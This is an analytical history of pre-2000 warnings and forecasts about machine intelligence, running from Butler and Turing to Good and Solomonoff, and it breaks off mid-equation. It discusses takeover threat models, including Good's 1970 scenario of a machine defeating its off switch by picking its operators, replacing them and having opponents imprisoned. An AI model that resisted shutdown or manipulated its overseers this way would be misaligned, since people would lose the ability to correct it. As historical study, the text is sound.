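# Warnings, Forecasts and Scenario Planning about Machine Intelligence before 2000

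## What counts as foresight about machine intelligence

Machine intelligence is an older, mainly British name for artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers often reserved the phrase for machines with abilities comparable to a human's. Its best-known user was Donald Michie, who became director of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966 (Royal Society, *Brain boxes*, 2025). In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie wrote that "artificial intelligence" was "not an entirely happy" term, because the research sought a theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur, not only in artefacts.

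Writers worried about intelligent machines before anyone could build a computer. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, traces the concern to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. It then cites three mathematicians: Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines). By the end of 1999, the record also included press scares, surveys, official reports and military arguments. People who have reviewed this record disagree about how much foresight it shows, and much of the disagreement arises because they use "foresight" to mean very different things.

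### What machines could do

Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, dates the American computer ENIAC to 1945 and the Manchester Mark I to 1949. The important advance of those years was the stored program. The Computer History Museum's *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* explains that a stored-program computer holds both software and data in its memory, so its operators can give it a new job without rewiring it. The early machines were used for calculation, and getting them to play good chess was still an ambition.

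McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written for a workshop held in 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Over the next fifteen years, programs learned to play games and solved some mathematical problems.

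Funding then fell. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council, and the government used his report, Lighthill (1973), *Artificial Intelligence*, to justify ending support at all but two universities. This account comes from one of the histories collected in Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. American military funding fell at about the same time.

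The 1980s brought expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue could only play chess. At the end of 1999 no machine came near a person's general ability.

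Expectations did not follow this curve. Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement about human-level machines between 1956 and 1973, when programs were feeble. The commercial boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow products, and the forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Anyone who warned about such machines in 1965 therefore had colleagues who expected them within a generation, but this was mostly no longer true in 1985.

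### A scale of foresight

In this report, a warning is a public or private statement that intelligent machines could cause serious harm, whether or not it comes with an argument. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen and when. A forecast of human-level machines need not include a warning, and many early ones were cheerful.

Foresight also varies in how much people committed to it. The table lists the levels of commitment from least to most, with a test for each.

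| Step | Test |
|---|---|
| Passing remark | Did someone say that intelligent machines could do serious harm? |
| Reasoned argument | Did the author give premises that a critic could dispute, and a conclusion that follows from them? |
| Expert survey | Did a number of knowledgeable people answer the same questions, and did someone record the spread of answers? |
| Official study | Did a government or international body order an inquiry into the danger and receive its findings? |
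| Scenario exercise | Did people work out several possible futures in order to test or prepare a decision? |
| Wargame | Did players in opposing roles make decisions whose results shaped the next move? |
| Standing body | Did an organisation have staff, a budget and a mandate to keep working on the danger? |

The first test is easy to pass. A 1953 magazine line that Atkinson reprints in *The Robots Are Coming* passes it, though it describes no mechanism and gives the reader nothing to check: "Our civilization is being invaded by a horde of mechanical men". Good's 1965 article does describe a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the resulting rapid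 growth in ability an "intelligence explosion". A critic can dispute a specific step in this argument, for example by suggesting that each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

A survey collects the opinions of many people. The earliest known example is Michie's 1972 survey, which asked computer scientists about the timing of human-level AI and about "takeover", the loss of human control over human affairs to machines. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on that timing until 2005. A Delphi study is a more elaborate survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses to each round. Both methods show the spread of opinion in a field, but not how hard the respondents had thought before they answered.

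The subject of an official study matters as much as who commissioned it. Lighthill wrote his official study of AI for a council that faced a growing number of grant applications and wanted to know whether the research deserved money. The study shows that officials were paying attention to the field, but it is not evidence that they were considering its dangers.

Scenario planning tests a decision against several possible futures. A wargame adds an opponent who is free to do something the organisers did not think of, which is the main reason for holding one. Both are easy to confuse with storytelling, but a novel about a robot revolt presents only one future, and its author decides how everybody behaves.

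Standing bodies are the rarest and most expensive form of foresight. Müller's example is a Max Planck Institute in West Germany for research into life in a scientific and technical world. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was its founding director, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas co-directed it from 1971. Müller takes it as a sign that major state funders thought such questions deserved their own institute. Its remit was far wider than intelligent machines, so it counts as foresight about technology in general, but whether it counts as foresight about machine intelligence remains open.

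The scale measures commitment, not accuracy, so a lone essayist can be right where an expensive exercise is worthless. The steps do not have to come in order, since a ministry could hold a wargame without ever surveying an expert. Each placing on the scale also applies to only one danger. In the same year, a country might have permanent staff working on accidental nuclear war but only a few essays on takeover.

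### Why a quotation proves so little

Short histories of the subject tend to be strings of quotations, which can be poor evidence even for the lowest step. For example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research on chatbots and similar systems, dates a version of this forecast to 1956, while Muehlhauser gives 1960 and Müller cites a 1965 book. Muehlhauser also checked the original passage and found that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Simon was describing a division of labour, and it isn't clear that he meant a machine with human-level intelligence.

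A worse case is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, with "incalculable" powers some months later. Minsky denied saying this, and other researchers who had dealt with the journalist complained of invented quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

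Even a genuine and well-argued warning shows only that someone had an idea. Preparation requires somebody with authority to spend money, alter a design or practise a response. For example, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972 where ten men from AI research and industry discussed threats arising from machine intelligence. They named specific dangers but put off action until the machines were more capable.

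### Three accounts of the record

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the most prominent proponent of the view that the world had ample warning and ignored it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) names Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky among those who raised concerns, and describes much of the response to such concerns as "denial". He has also compared humanity to someone who receives an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing its arrival in 30 to 50 years and, in the version retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, sends an out-of-office reply. Air Mail's *The View from Here* (August 2026) extends the complaint to Russell's own warnings since the 1990s, to which it says "no one much listened".

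The ample-warning account is strong because the warnings came from people who had helped to create the subject, and some of them described a mechanism. Wiener, for example, feared that the purpose people put into a machine might differ from what they really wanted. But Russell's examples of denial come from the 2010s, so they cannot show how researchers reacted in 1960 or 1980. The evidence also relies on a small number of quotations. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell quotes Turing's 1951 expectation that machines would "take control" and remarks that many in the audience have heard it before.

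Other writers see the early warnings as isolated speculation that gained importance in hindsight. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call most pre-2000 thought about human-level AI, and about keeping its behaviour in line with human values, "extremely speculative". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) places the fears of earlier decades mostly in "the realm of fantasy", and *Large Language Model Safety* describes early discussion as theoretical and largely unnoticed by researchers. An Oxford University Press blog article, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), goes further and treats Turing's famous remarks as satire on the alarmists. It points out that in 1951 he called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", and that a year later he predicted it would take at least 100 years for a computer to pass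 his test for thinking.

This hindsight account is a useful guard against reading later knowledge into old texts. It can also prove too much. Burden and colleagues cite Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he was defending the idea that machines could think, which is a separate matter from whether they would be dangerous. An argument like Good's did not need a working machine to be worth examining. And a long timetable is not a denial of risk. (The timetable itself has aged badly. The Oxford University Press article saw no reason in 2018 to doubt it; by 2026 Air Mail could write that the moment when people cannot tell a machine from a person seemed to have arrived.)

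The remaining account is that there was serious foresight, but it was aimed at other dangers. Müller finds that the ethical concerns of the 1960s were privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. In 1966 the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional society, adopted guidelines for its members' conduct. Two years later Weizsäcker asked how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a world that computers had transformed, and called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Elsewhere people argued about what cybernation, a 1960s word for automation directed by computers, would do to jobs, and worried about the reliability of the systems they were handing decisions to. Military debates focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and on launch on warning, which means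 firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed.

The historian Jill Lepore adds democracy to the list. Simon (2026) writes in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* that her new book is about how people ceded control of their democracy to machines. *Democracy v the machine*, a summary of her *Guardian* essay by the investment firm Marcellus, includes a warning from the late 1960s by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool that personalised news would leave each citizen in a little world of his own. Lepore concludes that nobody heeded such warnings. She agrees with Russell about the neglect but writes about a different danger, so the accounts are more compatible than they look.

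The other-dangers account leaves unclear which harms count as dangers of machine intelligence. A government databank can destroy privacy without being intelligent, so foreseeing that harm is not necessarily foreseeing what intelligent machines might do. Some authors wrote about both kinds of danger. Wiener, whom *TASRA* cites for the problem of machines with the wrong purpose, also wrote in 1950 that machines "helpless by themselves" could help one group of people to control the rest.

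### The questions that divide them

If the hindsight account is right, we should find that experts made stray comments about the risk but seldom assessed it collectively. Evidence that researchers considered the danger together, as a question about their own work, would count heavily against that account. It would not prove Russell's side right, because people can assess a risk and honestly conclude that it is small or distant.

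The other-dangers account makes the most specific prediction about what institutions studied. It predicts many reports on employment, privacy and system failure that leave out machine takeover or give it only a paragraph. A substantial government inquiry into loss of control to machines would count against this account, and even more strongly against the view that the idea appeared only in fiction.

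A scenario exercise or wargame on machine intelligence would show that a warning had reached people whose job is to prepare for contingencies. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that it had not, since planners kept many military games secret and did not always preserve records of the others.

One question is whether a warning changed anything, such as a law, a budget, a design rule or a habit among researchers. A warning can fairly be called ignored only if people in a position to act heard it and did nothing, and the absence of a result is not enough to show that. Change could also work against foresight. According to Marcellus's summary of Lepore, Newt Gingrich shut the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the one federal body in the United States charged with weighing the consequences of new technology.

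## The fear that machines would replace humans, from Butler to Turing

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a daily newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a young English settler who had been reading Charles Darwin. *On the Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863), applied Darwin's theory to clocks, steam engines and tobacco pipes.

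### Butler's argument

Butler begins by arguing that machines descend from earlier machines. He treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the primitive forms of mechanical life, and the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* as their descendants. Machines vary, as animals do, and people keep building the varieties that serve them, so usefulness to humans plays the role that natural selection plays for plants and animals. The pocket watch, for example, came from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thought it might one day make clocks extinct.

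Butler then argued that machines had advanced at "gigantic strides" while animals and plants had changed slowly, because human selection works faster than natural selection, though it makes more mistakes. He added that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for the human race.

Butler next argued that people were becoming dependent on machines. Every day, he wrote, more men tended them and more spent their working lives improving them. He concluded that if machines improve faster than people do, and people cannot manage without them, machine supremacy is "simply a question of time".

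Butler described a fairly comfortable life under the machines. Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would treat people kindly because they needed them to feed and repair machines and, above all, to build new ones. Machines already helped to make other machines, but Butler thought they were very far from being able to breed without human help.

Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, writing that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". If readers replied that this was impossible, he said, that proved their servitude had already begun. But people could not give up wheat either, and that does not make them its servants. To show that machines rule people, Butler needs some reason to think that people no longer choose which machines to build.

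According to Butler's preface, as reported in *Butler and Mesopotamia* (Primrose, 1960), the novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have given up their machines, grew out of the letter. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, identifies several ideas that the novel added. People might grow physically weak if machines looked after them too well, because nothing would weed out the unfit. Machines might live like parasites, with humans unwittingly driving their evolution. Different kinds of machines might also reproduce collectively, which helps the original argument because a machine does not need its own reproductive organs if other machines can make it.

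Butler's letter is plainly meant to be funny. A footnote presents the little knob under the bowl of a pipe as a vestigial organ, the letter mentions courtship between steam engines, and Butler ends by offering the whole subject free of charge to the local Philosophical Society. But scholars disagree about whom he was mocking. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, says that he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, takes the target to be Darwin. On this reading, if life arose from ordinary matter, a Darwinian must either accept that machines could come to life or explain why not.

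Butler's later recollections fit the second account better. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he recalled wondering whether life was only a very intricate mechanism and, if so, why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. In another early piece, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he argued nearly the opposite, that machines extend human powers and that humans and machines evolve together.

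*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, lists Butler's 1863 letter as a recommendation to give up machine technology. That reads the remedy much too literally. A critic can examine the letter's argument about selection and dependence whether or not Butler wanted machines destroyed.

### Robots and machines that redesign themselves

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for a forced labourer. His robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human except one. Butler had imagined humans slowly becoming dependent on machines without noticing in time, whereas Čapek imagined a workers' revolt. According to *The Next Evolution*, Čapek was the only early author to do much with the idea that humans might control how the robots reproduce. Most of the others treated the evolution of machines as inevitable, and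 Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal saw little hope of stopping it short of abandoning technology.

Magazine writers of the late 1920s and 1930s added the idea of a machine that designs its own successor. In Butler's account, people select among machines, so machines can improve only as fast as people think of improvements. In stories by S. Fowler Wright and John W. Campbell, machines design the next generation themselves, and improvement speeds up because each generation is a better designer than the last. I. J. Good later developed this idea into his argument for an intelligence explosion.

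The stories did not all end badly. In Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), human creativity and machine logic work well together. In his story *The Machine*, people come to worship the machine that provides for them, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again. In Jack Williamson's darker *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines with orders to serve people and guard them from harm lobotomise those who resist.

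These writers supplied a good hypothesis, but fiction cannot show that it is likely. Campbell's machines improve without limit because he wrote them that way. The number of gloomy stories is also weak evidence, because magazines have more reason to publish stories about disaster than about uneventful progress. *The Next Evolution* adds that nearly all the early authors were young white men, and cautions that this may have tilted their visions towards dystopia.

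### Von Neumann's threshold

Butler had said that people could hardly conceive how machines would reproduce. In September 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann described how they could, in a lecture published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He developed the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and these appear in the posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

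He started from the puzzle that living things reproduce, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, yet machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for building it.

To resolve the puzzle, von Neumann imagined large numbers of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir. Machine A reads an instruction, a coded description of some machine, and builds that machine from the parts. Machine B copies instructions. A control mechanism, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

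The combination of A, B and C forms machine D. When D receives an instruction that describes D, it builds another D and gives it a copy of that instruction, so the new machine can do everything the original could. This is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes the instruction that describes it.

The instruction can also describe another machine, F, along with D. The automaton then reproduces itself and makes F as well. If an accident alters the part of the instruction that describes F, the descendants still reproduce but make something different instead of F. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation.

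He concluded that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself, while one above that level can build others that are equally complex or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He said he had no good estimate of the minimum number of parts, but guessed that it was in the millions.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* credits him with coming very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The claim has some merit, since by "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, which is close to intelligence. But he admitted that the concept was still vague. He argued that complexity could grow but didn't say how fast, and no part of his construction designs a better successor.

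Von Neumann's purposes were also different. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* says he aimed to find the minimum complexity that evolution requires, while *From Idea to Reality*, a companion chapter to *The Next Evolution*, stresses his wish for complex automata that could solve real problems. He did not describe the threshold as dangerous in either set of lectures, so the idea does not count as a warning. But it did remove a common-sense objection to other people's fears, namely that a machine could never make anything cleverer than itself.

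### "Electronic brains" in the newspapers

By then the fear had reached the general public. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, a wartime Allied commander, announced a "revolution of the mind" in a speech that newspapers around the world reported. He said engineers were designing machines that would exercise choice and judgement, and even play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

The newspapers went much further. The Oxford University Press article on Turing quotes some of their predictions, including that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that people would end as "degenerate serfs" or as button-pushers serving an aristocracy of super-minds. Others expected thinking machines to make essential workers redundant. When engineers showed a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Turing had designed, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".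 At least one scientist shared the unease. In 1948 William Grey Walter, an early cyberneticist quoted by Proudfoot, saw "something sinister" in the new "mechanical monsters".

This coverage strongly suggests that some people outside a few laboratories had heard of the danger, but it is poor evidence of foresight. The machines did arithmetic, and the phrases don't include any explanation of how a calculator would come to rule anybody. They may even have made the subject harder to discuss, since Turing noted in 1951 that most scientists were "contemptuous" of the popular belief that computers were a sort of brain.

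Turing had already been drawn into a public row. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, attacked the idea of thinking machines in a lecture. *The Times* reported his view that no machine would write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

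Gonçalves describes how people reacted to Turing. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and warned that even materialists might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that Turing had probably not meant the sonnet remark "to be taken too seriously". The argument about whether he was joking therefore began before the broadcasts that made it famous.

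### Turing's two talks

Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He disputed the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", arguing that a fairly simple machine could learn from experience, under a teacher, until it could deal with a far greater range of situations. For example, it might keep an index of the situations it had met, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad.

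Toward the end of the talk, Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. Stuart Russell quotes this line about control in his talks.

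Turing's reasons support his claim that machines would outstrip people better than his claim that they would take control. Machines that never die can keep everything they learn, and machines that talk to each other can share it, so they could plausibly pull ahead. But they could outwit people without taking control, so Turing needed a further premise, perhaps that the machines would want power or that people would hand it to them. Butler had such a premise, that people come to depend on machines they cannot give up. Turing mentioned Butler's novel but did not repeat this argument.

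The BBC broadcast the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. Turing spent most of it defending the description of computers as brains. He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. He argued that if the brain is a machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, a large enough computer could imitate it. He acknowledged that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied such prediction was possible even in theory, that the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's, and that nobody knew how to write the program.

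Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace bears directly on the control of machines. She had written in the nineteenth century that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing replied that people can give an order without understanding its consequences.

Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, which amounted to dislike of the idea. If a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might supersede us too, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. "But this new danger is much closer", he said, and if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.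 Speakers on the subject usually offered some comfort, such as a human quality that no machine could imitate. Turing offered none because he believed "that no such bounds can be set".

### A warning or a provocation

Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the visions of the future in these talks were no doubt "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot finds "gentle mockery" in them, with a serious edge. The Oxford University Press article makes the strongest claim, that Turing signalled his irony by citing *Erewhon*, a satire, before the remark about the pig and the rat.

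The scripts do not support this. Turing cited *Erewhon* in the heretical talk, immediately after saying that the machines would take control. The pig and the rat come from *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which never mentions Butler. Proudfoot also presents the pig and the rat as Turing's answer to newspapers that had protested about his interview in *The Times*, although that interview took place two years earlier. She then combines "take control", from the heretical talk, with the timetable from *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Nobody can settle the matter by listening to his tone of voice, because no recording of him survives, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical.

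The word "remote" is also weaker evidence than it looks. Turing's full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", in contrast to the millions of years that pigs would need to replace humans, and he added that the prospect "can give us anxiety". In the same talk he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. In 1952 he allowed a hundred years. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, judges that today's generative AI systems can pass his test, which would put the event between those two dates. Neither date conflicts with a rapid takeover afterwards, since in the heretical talk Turing expected rapid progress only once machine thinking had begun.

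A better reason to think Turing was probably serious is that he repeated the joke for five years, to mathematicians, philosophers and radio listeners. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's lectures, reports and papers every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, the first objection to intelligent machines that Turing listed was people's unwillingness to admit that they could have rivals in intellectual power. In a 1950 philosophy paper, he called a version of this objection "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot.

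But this also counts against treating Turing as an advocate of caution. He raised the fear of rivals to dismiss it as a reason for disbelief, and in 1948 he called it "purely emotional" and not really in need of refuting. He ended the 1950 paper hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. In neither broadcast did he ask anyone to slow down or look for a safeguard, and he mentioned switching machines off only in a remark about wounded pride. He did call the prospect a danger, so the talks can fairly be counted as warnings in a broad sense, but he was urging people to believe that it was possible, and he wanted the research to go ahead.

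Gonçalves explains the combination by reading the talks as a utopian satire on intellectuals who used their standing to keep power. Machines would make the intellectuals' work routine, and Turing hoped that machines taught by individuals would spread power more widely. This reading accounts well for the jibes about intellectuals in the heretical talk, but it fits the May broadcast less well, because Turing said there that the whole species would be humbled.

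## Machines that design better machines: Good, Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge

Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people by learning and by talking to each other. Von Neumann described machines that could build others more complex than themselves. Neither described a machine that uses its own intelligence to design a cleverer one. That idea had appeared mostly in magazine fiction until June 1959, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, included it in a research report for IBM.

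Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to work designing an even better one. (Perceptrons were an early kind of artificial neural network.) An "explosion" would then follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought it important to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good described a mechanism, a danger and a remedy, which is more than Turing offered in either of his broadcasts, but didn't explain how anyone would give a machine an aim.

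### From a lizard to an oracle

Three years later, Good set out the steps more fully in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop far faster than it ever had.

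He gave no evidence for the relative prices of these steps, but he anticipated some objections. A selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. Critics said that a machine without pleasure or pain could have no motives. He replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings.

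Good's machines would also advise on politics and economics. Their advice would be needed because the machines would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He wanted there to be only one machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. He did not explain how the United Nations would control the combined machine.

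He guessed, "for what it is worth", that the date would be 1978. He expected the cost to be very high, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. But electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons, so he thought his figure might be too high. In any case, he thought the machine would be well worth its cost.

Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might then be superb at retrieving information but write only uninspired poetry, and an explosion in science would depend on specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. At the end of the chapter, the book's editor objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress. Psychical research was a poor example to choose,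 but the objection is a good one, because a cleverer thinker still has to wait for experiments, and some fields lack the evidence needed for progress.

### The 1965 argument and its condition

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It also contains the most quoted passage about the intelligence explosion, in which Good argued that such a machine would be better than any person at designing machines, so it could start a chain of ever better designs and leave human intelligence far behind.

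Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the design of later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

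The argument in the passage has two gaps, though an article in Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". First, Good compared the machine with any one person, and no single person designs a computer. A machine could be a better designer than every individual engineer and still be worse than several thousand engineers who share their work. Second, even if the machine could outdo the whole profession, it would follow only that the next machine would be better. That machine might be only slightly better, or take a long time to arrive.

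By making docility a condition, Good was relying on the machine to solve a problem that people would have to solve before they switched it on. If a machine will tell people truthfully how to control it, they already control it in the way that matters most. Readers can easily miss the condition, since at least one online collection of Good's quotations cuts the sentence off before reaching it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to this 1965 article, although Good had published its core in 1959, along with a blunter statement of the danger.

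### Why the off switch might fail

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he no longer wrote as if its help would be enough. He described its dangers as well as its promise, and called for an organisation to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to think about them.

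Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power supply so they could switch a machine off. Good's reply, reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, describes how a machine could get around this through a series of recommendations that each looked sensible. It could recommend who should operate the switch, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and finally, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

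The weak point is the first recommendation. Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on and that its owners would consult it about its own staff. If they had someone else choose the operators without asking the machine, the plan could not begin. But they would have to keep ignoring an adviser that was right about nearly everything else, perhaps for decades. Good's argument is therefore a good reason to have other safeguards besides an off switch, but it doesn't justify going without one.

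He also described the worst case, in which machines replaced people and were not conscious. Their society would carry on in a complex way, but nobody would be there to be interested in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, which he considered better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and whose value he judged to be negative.

Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. He said this was his main reason for raising the subject, and that someone should start an association to consider it. A permanent organisation would have been the strongest form of commitment, but apparently nobody acted on his request at the time.

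In 1982 Good turned to the ethics of such machines. Philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, so he suggested that one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. This proposal has the same flaw as the docility condition, because people would need to trust the machine's motives before they could accept its account of right and wrong. Good had explained in 1970 why they should not take those motives for granted.

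### How quickly the redesigns must come

Whether better machines lead to an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes 2 years and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The total time in years is then 2 + 2r + 2r² + ..., which equals 2/(1 − r) if r is less than 1.

If r is 1/2, the redesigns take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and even an endless series of them takes only 4 years in total. If r is 0.9, the total is 20 years. If r is 1, every redesign takes 2 years and the total has no limit. Machines might still improve steadily, doubling their ability in about 15 years if each redesign added 10 per cent, but there would be no explosion. If r is greater than 1, each redesign takes longer than the last and progress slows.

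Good's premises do not fix the value of r. A better designer works faster, which lowers r, but the easy improvements tend to come first, which raises it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later put the same problem in economic terms by treating Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence.

A low r is not enough by itself either. With r at 1/2, the eleventh redesign would have to take about 17 hours, including any building and testing. Each redesign could also improve ability by less than the one before. If the first improves it by 50 per cent, the second by 25 per cent, the third by 12.5 per cent and so on, even an endless series produces a machine only about 2.4 times as able as the original.

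### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on inductive inference, the problem of learning general rules from data, tried to quantify the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He also closed one of the gaps in Good's argument by distinguishing a machine with the ability of one person from one with the ability of the whole computer science community.

His milestones started with a general theory of problem solving. He thought this theory could take 1 to 50 years to develop, most likely 2 to 25, and that it was the main bottleneck, partly because industry was luring bright students away from theoretical work. Perhaps five or ten years after that, one machine would be able to work usefully on improving itself, and another would be able to read almost any English text. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow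 a few years later.

The evidence on self-improvement was discouraging. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, failed to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself, although Lenat remained optimistic.

Solomonoff's equations apply only after machines can do the work of computer scientists. He wrote c for the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and set it to 1 at the start. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for the rate of spending on machine researchers. The two equations are:

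dc/dt = R x

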